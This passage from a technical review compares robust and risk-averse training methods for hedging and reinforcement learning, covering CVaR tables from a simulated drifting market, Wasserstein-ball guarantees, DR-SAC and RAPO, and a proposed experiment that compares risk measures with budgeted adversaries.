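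The sensitivity measures how fast losses rise as paths move, and the standard deviation measures how much losses differ between paths. The function φ defines the divergence. A policy can therefore be robust to reweighting the paths but fragile to moving them, or the reverse. For example, if every path produces the same loss, reweighting cannot raise the average loss, but moving the paths still might.

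The simulated market changed steadily over eight periods. Schneider and colleagues trained on the first five, chose the budgets on the sixth and tested on the last two. Every network minimised CVaR, so the comparison isolates what an ambiguity set adds to a risk measure. The table gives the CVaR of the hedging loss, averaged over five random seeds. In the last two columns, recent paths also start with more weight.

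| Training | Period 7 | Period 8 | Period 7, recent paths favoured | Period 8, recent paths favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR only | 7.95 | 8.99 | 7.74 | 8.71 |
| With reweighting | 7.24 | 8.13 | 7.10 | 7.92 |
| With moved paths | 7.05 | 7.81 | 6.98 | 7.77 |
| With both | 6.64 | 7.27 | 6.60 | 7.22 |

Combining reweighting and movement lowered CVaR in the last period by 19%, from 8.99 to 7.27, and raised the average loss by about 1%. This is good evidence that the combination helps in a changed environment. The gap between reweighting alone and movement alone is too small to rank them, given the variation between seeds. Schneider and colleagues also simulated a market that did not change, and the combination gained more in the changing market.

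The design helps the adversary in one respect, because the market changed linearly and became harder to hedge, and the direction of change was already visible in the training periods and in the period used to choose the budgets. Training against an adversary that emphasises high losses therefore prepares the policy for roughly what comes next, but it would be less useful if the market became calmer. The eight methods also do not include plain CVaR at a smaller α, which would show whether the reweighting layer does anything that a more cautious risk measure could not.

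Schneider and colleagues also prove that if the market's distribution moves by at most a known distance from one period to the next, a large enough Wasserstein ball around the weighted sample contains the next period's distribution with high probability. The radius has one part for this movement and another for sampling error. Giving recent paths more weight reduces the movement part but increases the sampling error part, because the weighted sample then depends mostly on fewer paths. The experiments do not test this guarantee, because the adversarial training budgets came from validation rather than the theorem.

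A further test used market models fitted to the prices of five companies in three successive periods, one each for training, validation and testing. The joint method had a lower entropic risk than ordinary training in six of ten comparisons and the same risk in three. The test paths were again simulated, although from a model fitted to later prices, and prices fell less sharply in the test period than in the training period.

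### Comparing the two sides of one dual pair

A direct test of the equivalence would compare a policy trained with a risk measure to one trained against an adversary limited to exactly that measure's envelope. DR-SAC, RAPO and the two hedging studies do not make this comparison. RAPO's tests include both EPOpt and a learned adversary, but the two guard against different distributions, so a difference in their results does not show whether the risk measure or the adversary is better for training.

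The closest comparison is between the two versions of DR-SAC, which use the same ball and formula but find θ in different ways. The faster version did slightly better after small changes to the pendulum's length, even though the slower one solved each problem more accurately. The slower version also trained for 8,000 steps instead of 10,000. Two programs with the same objective can produce different policies for reasons unrelated to the objective.

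A proper test could use a small grid where the lowest possible CVaR is known. One policy would come from the method that tracks accumulated cost. The other would train against an adversary that has a single budget for the whole run. This adversary would need to track how much of the budget it has used, because a memoryless adversary can be too weak. Both policies should reach the known minimum, and if one doesn't, its training has failed. They could still behave differently on a changed grid, since several policies can have the same lowest CVaR and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them. The experimenter would have to repeat both methods with many random seeds to tell whether such a difference reflects an advantage of one method or just which of these policies each run happened to find.
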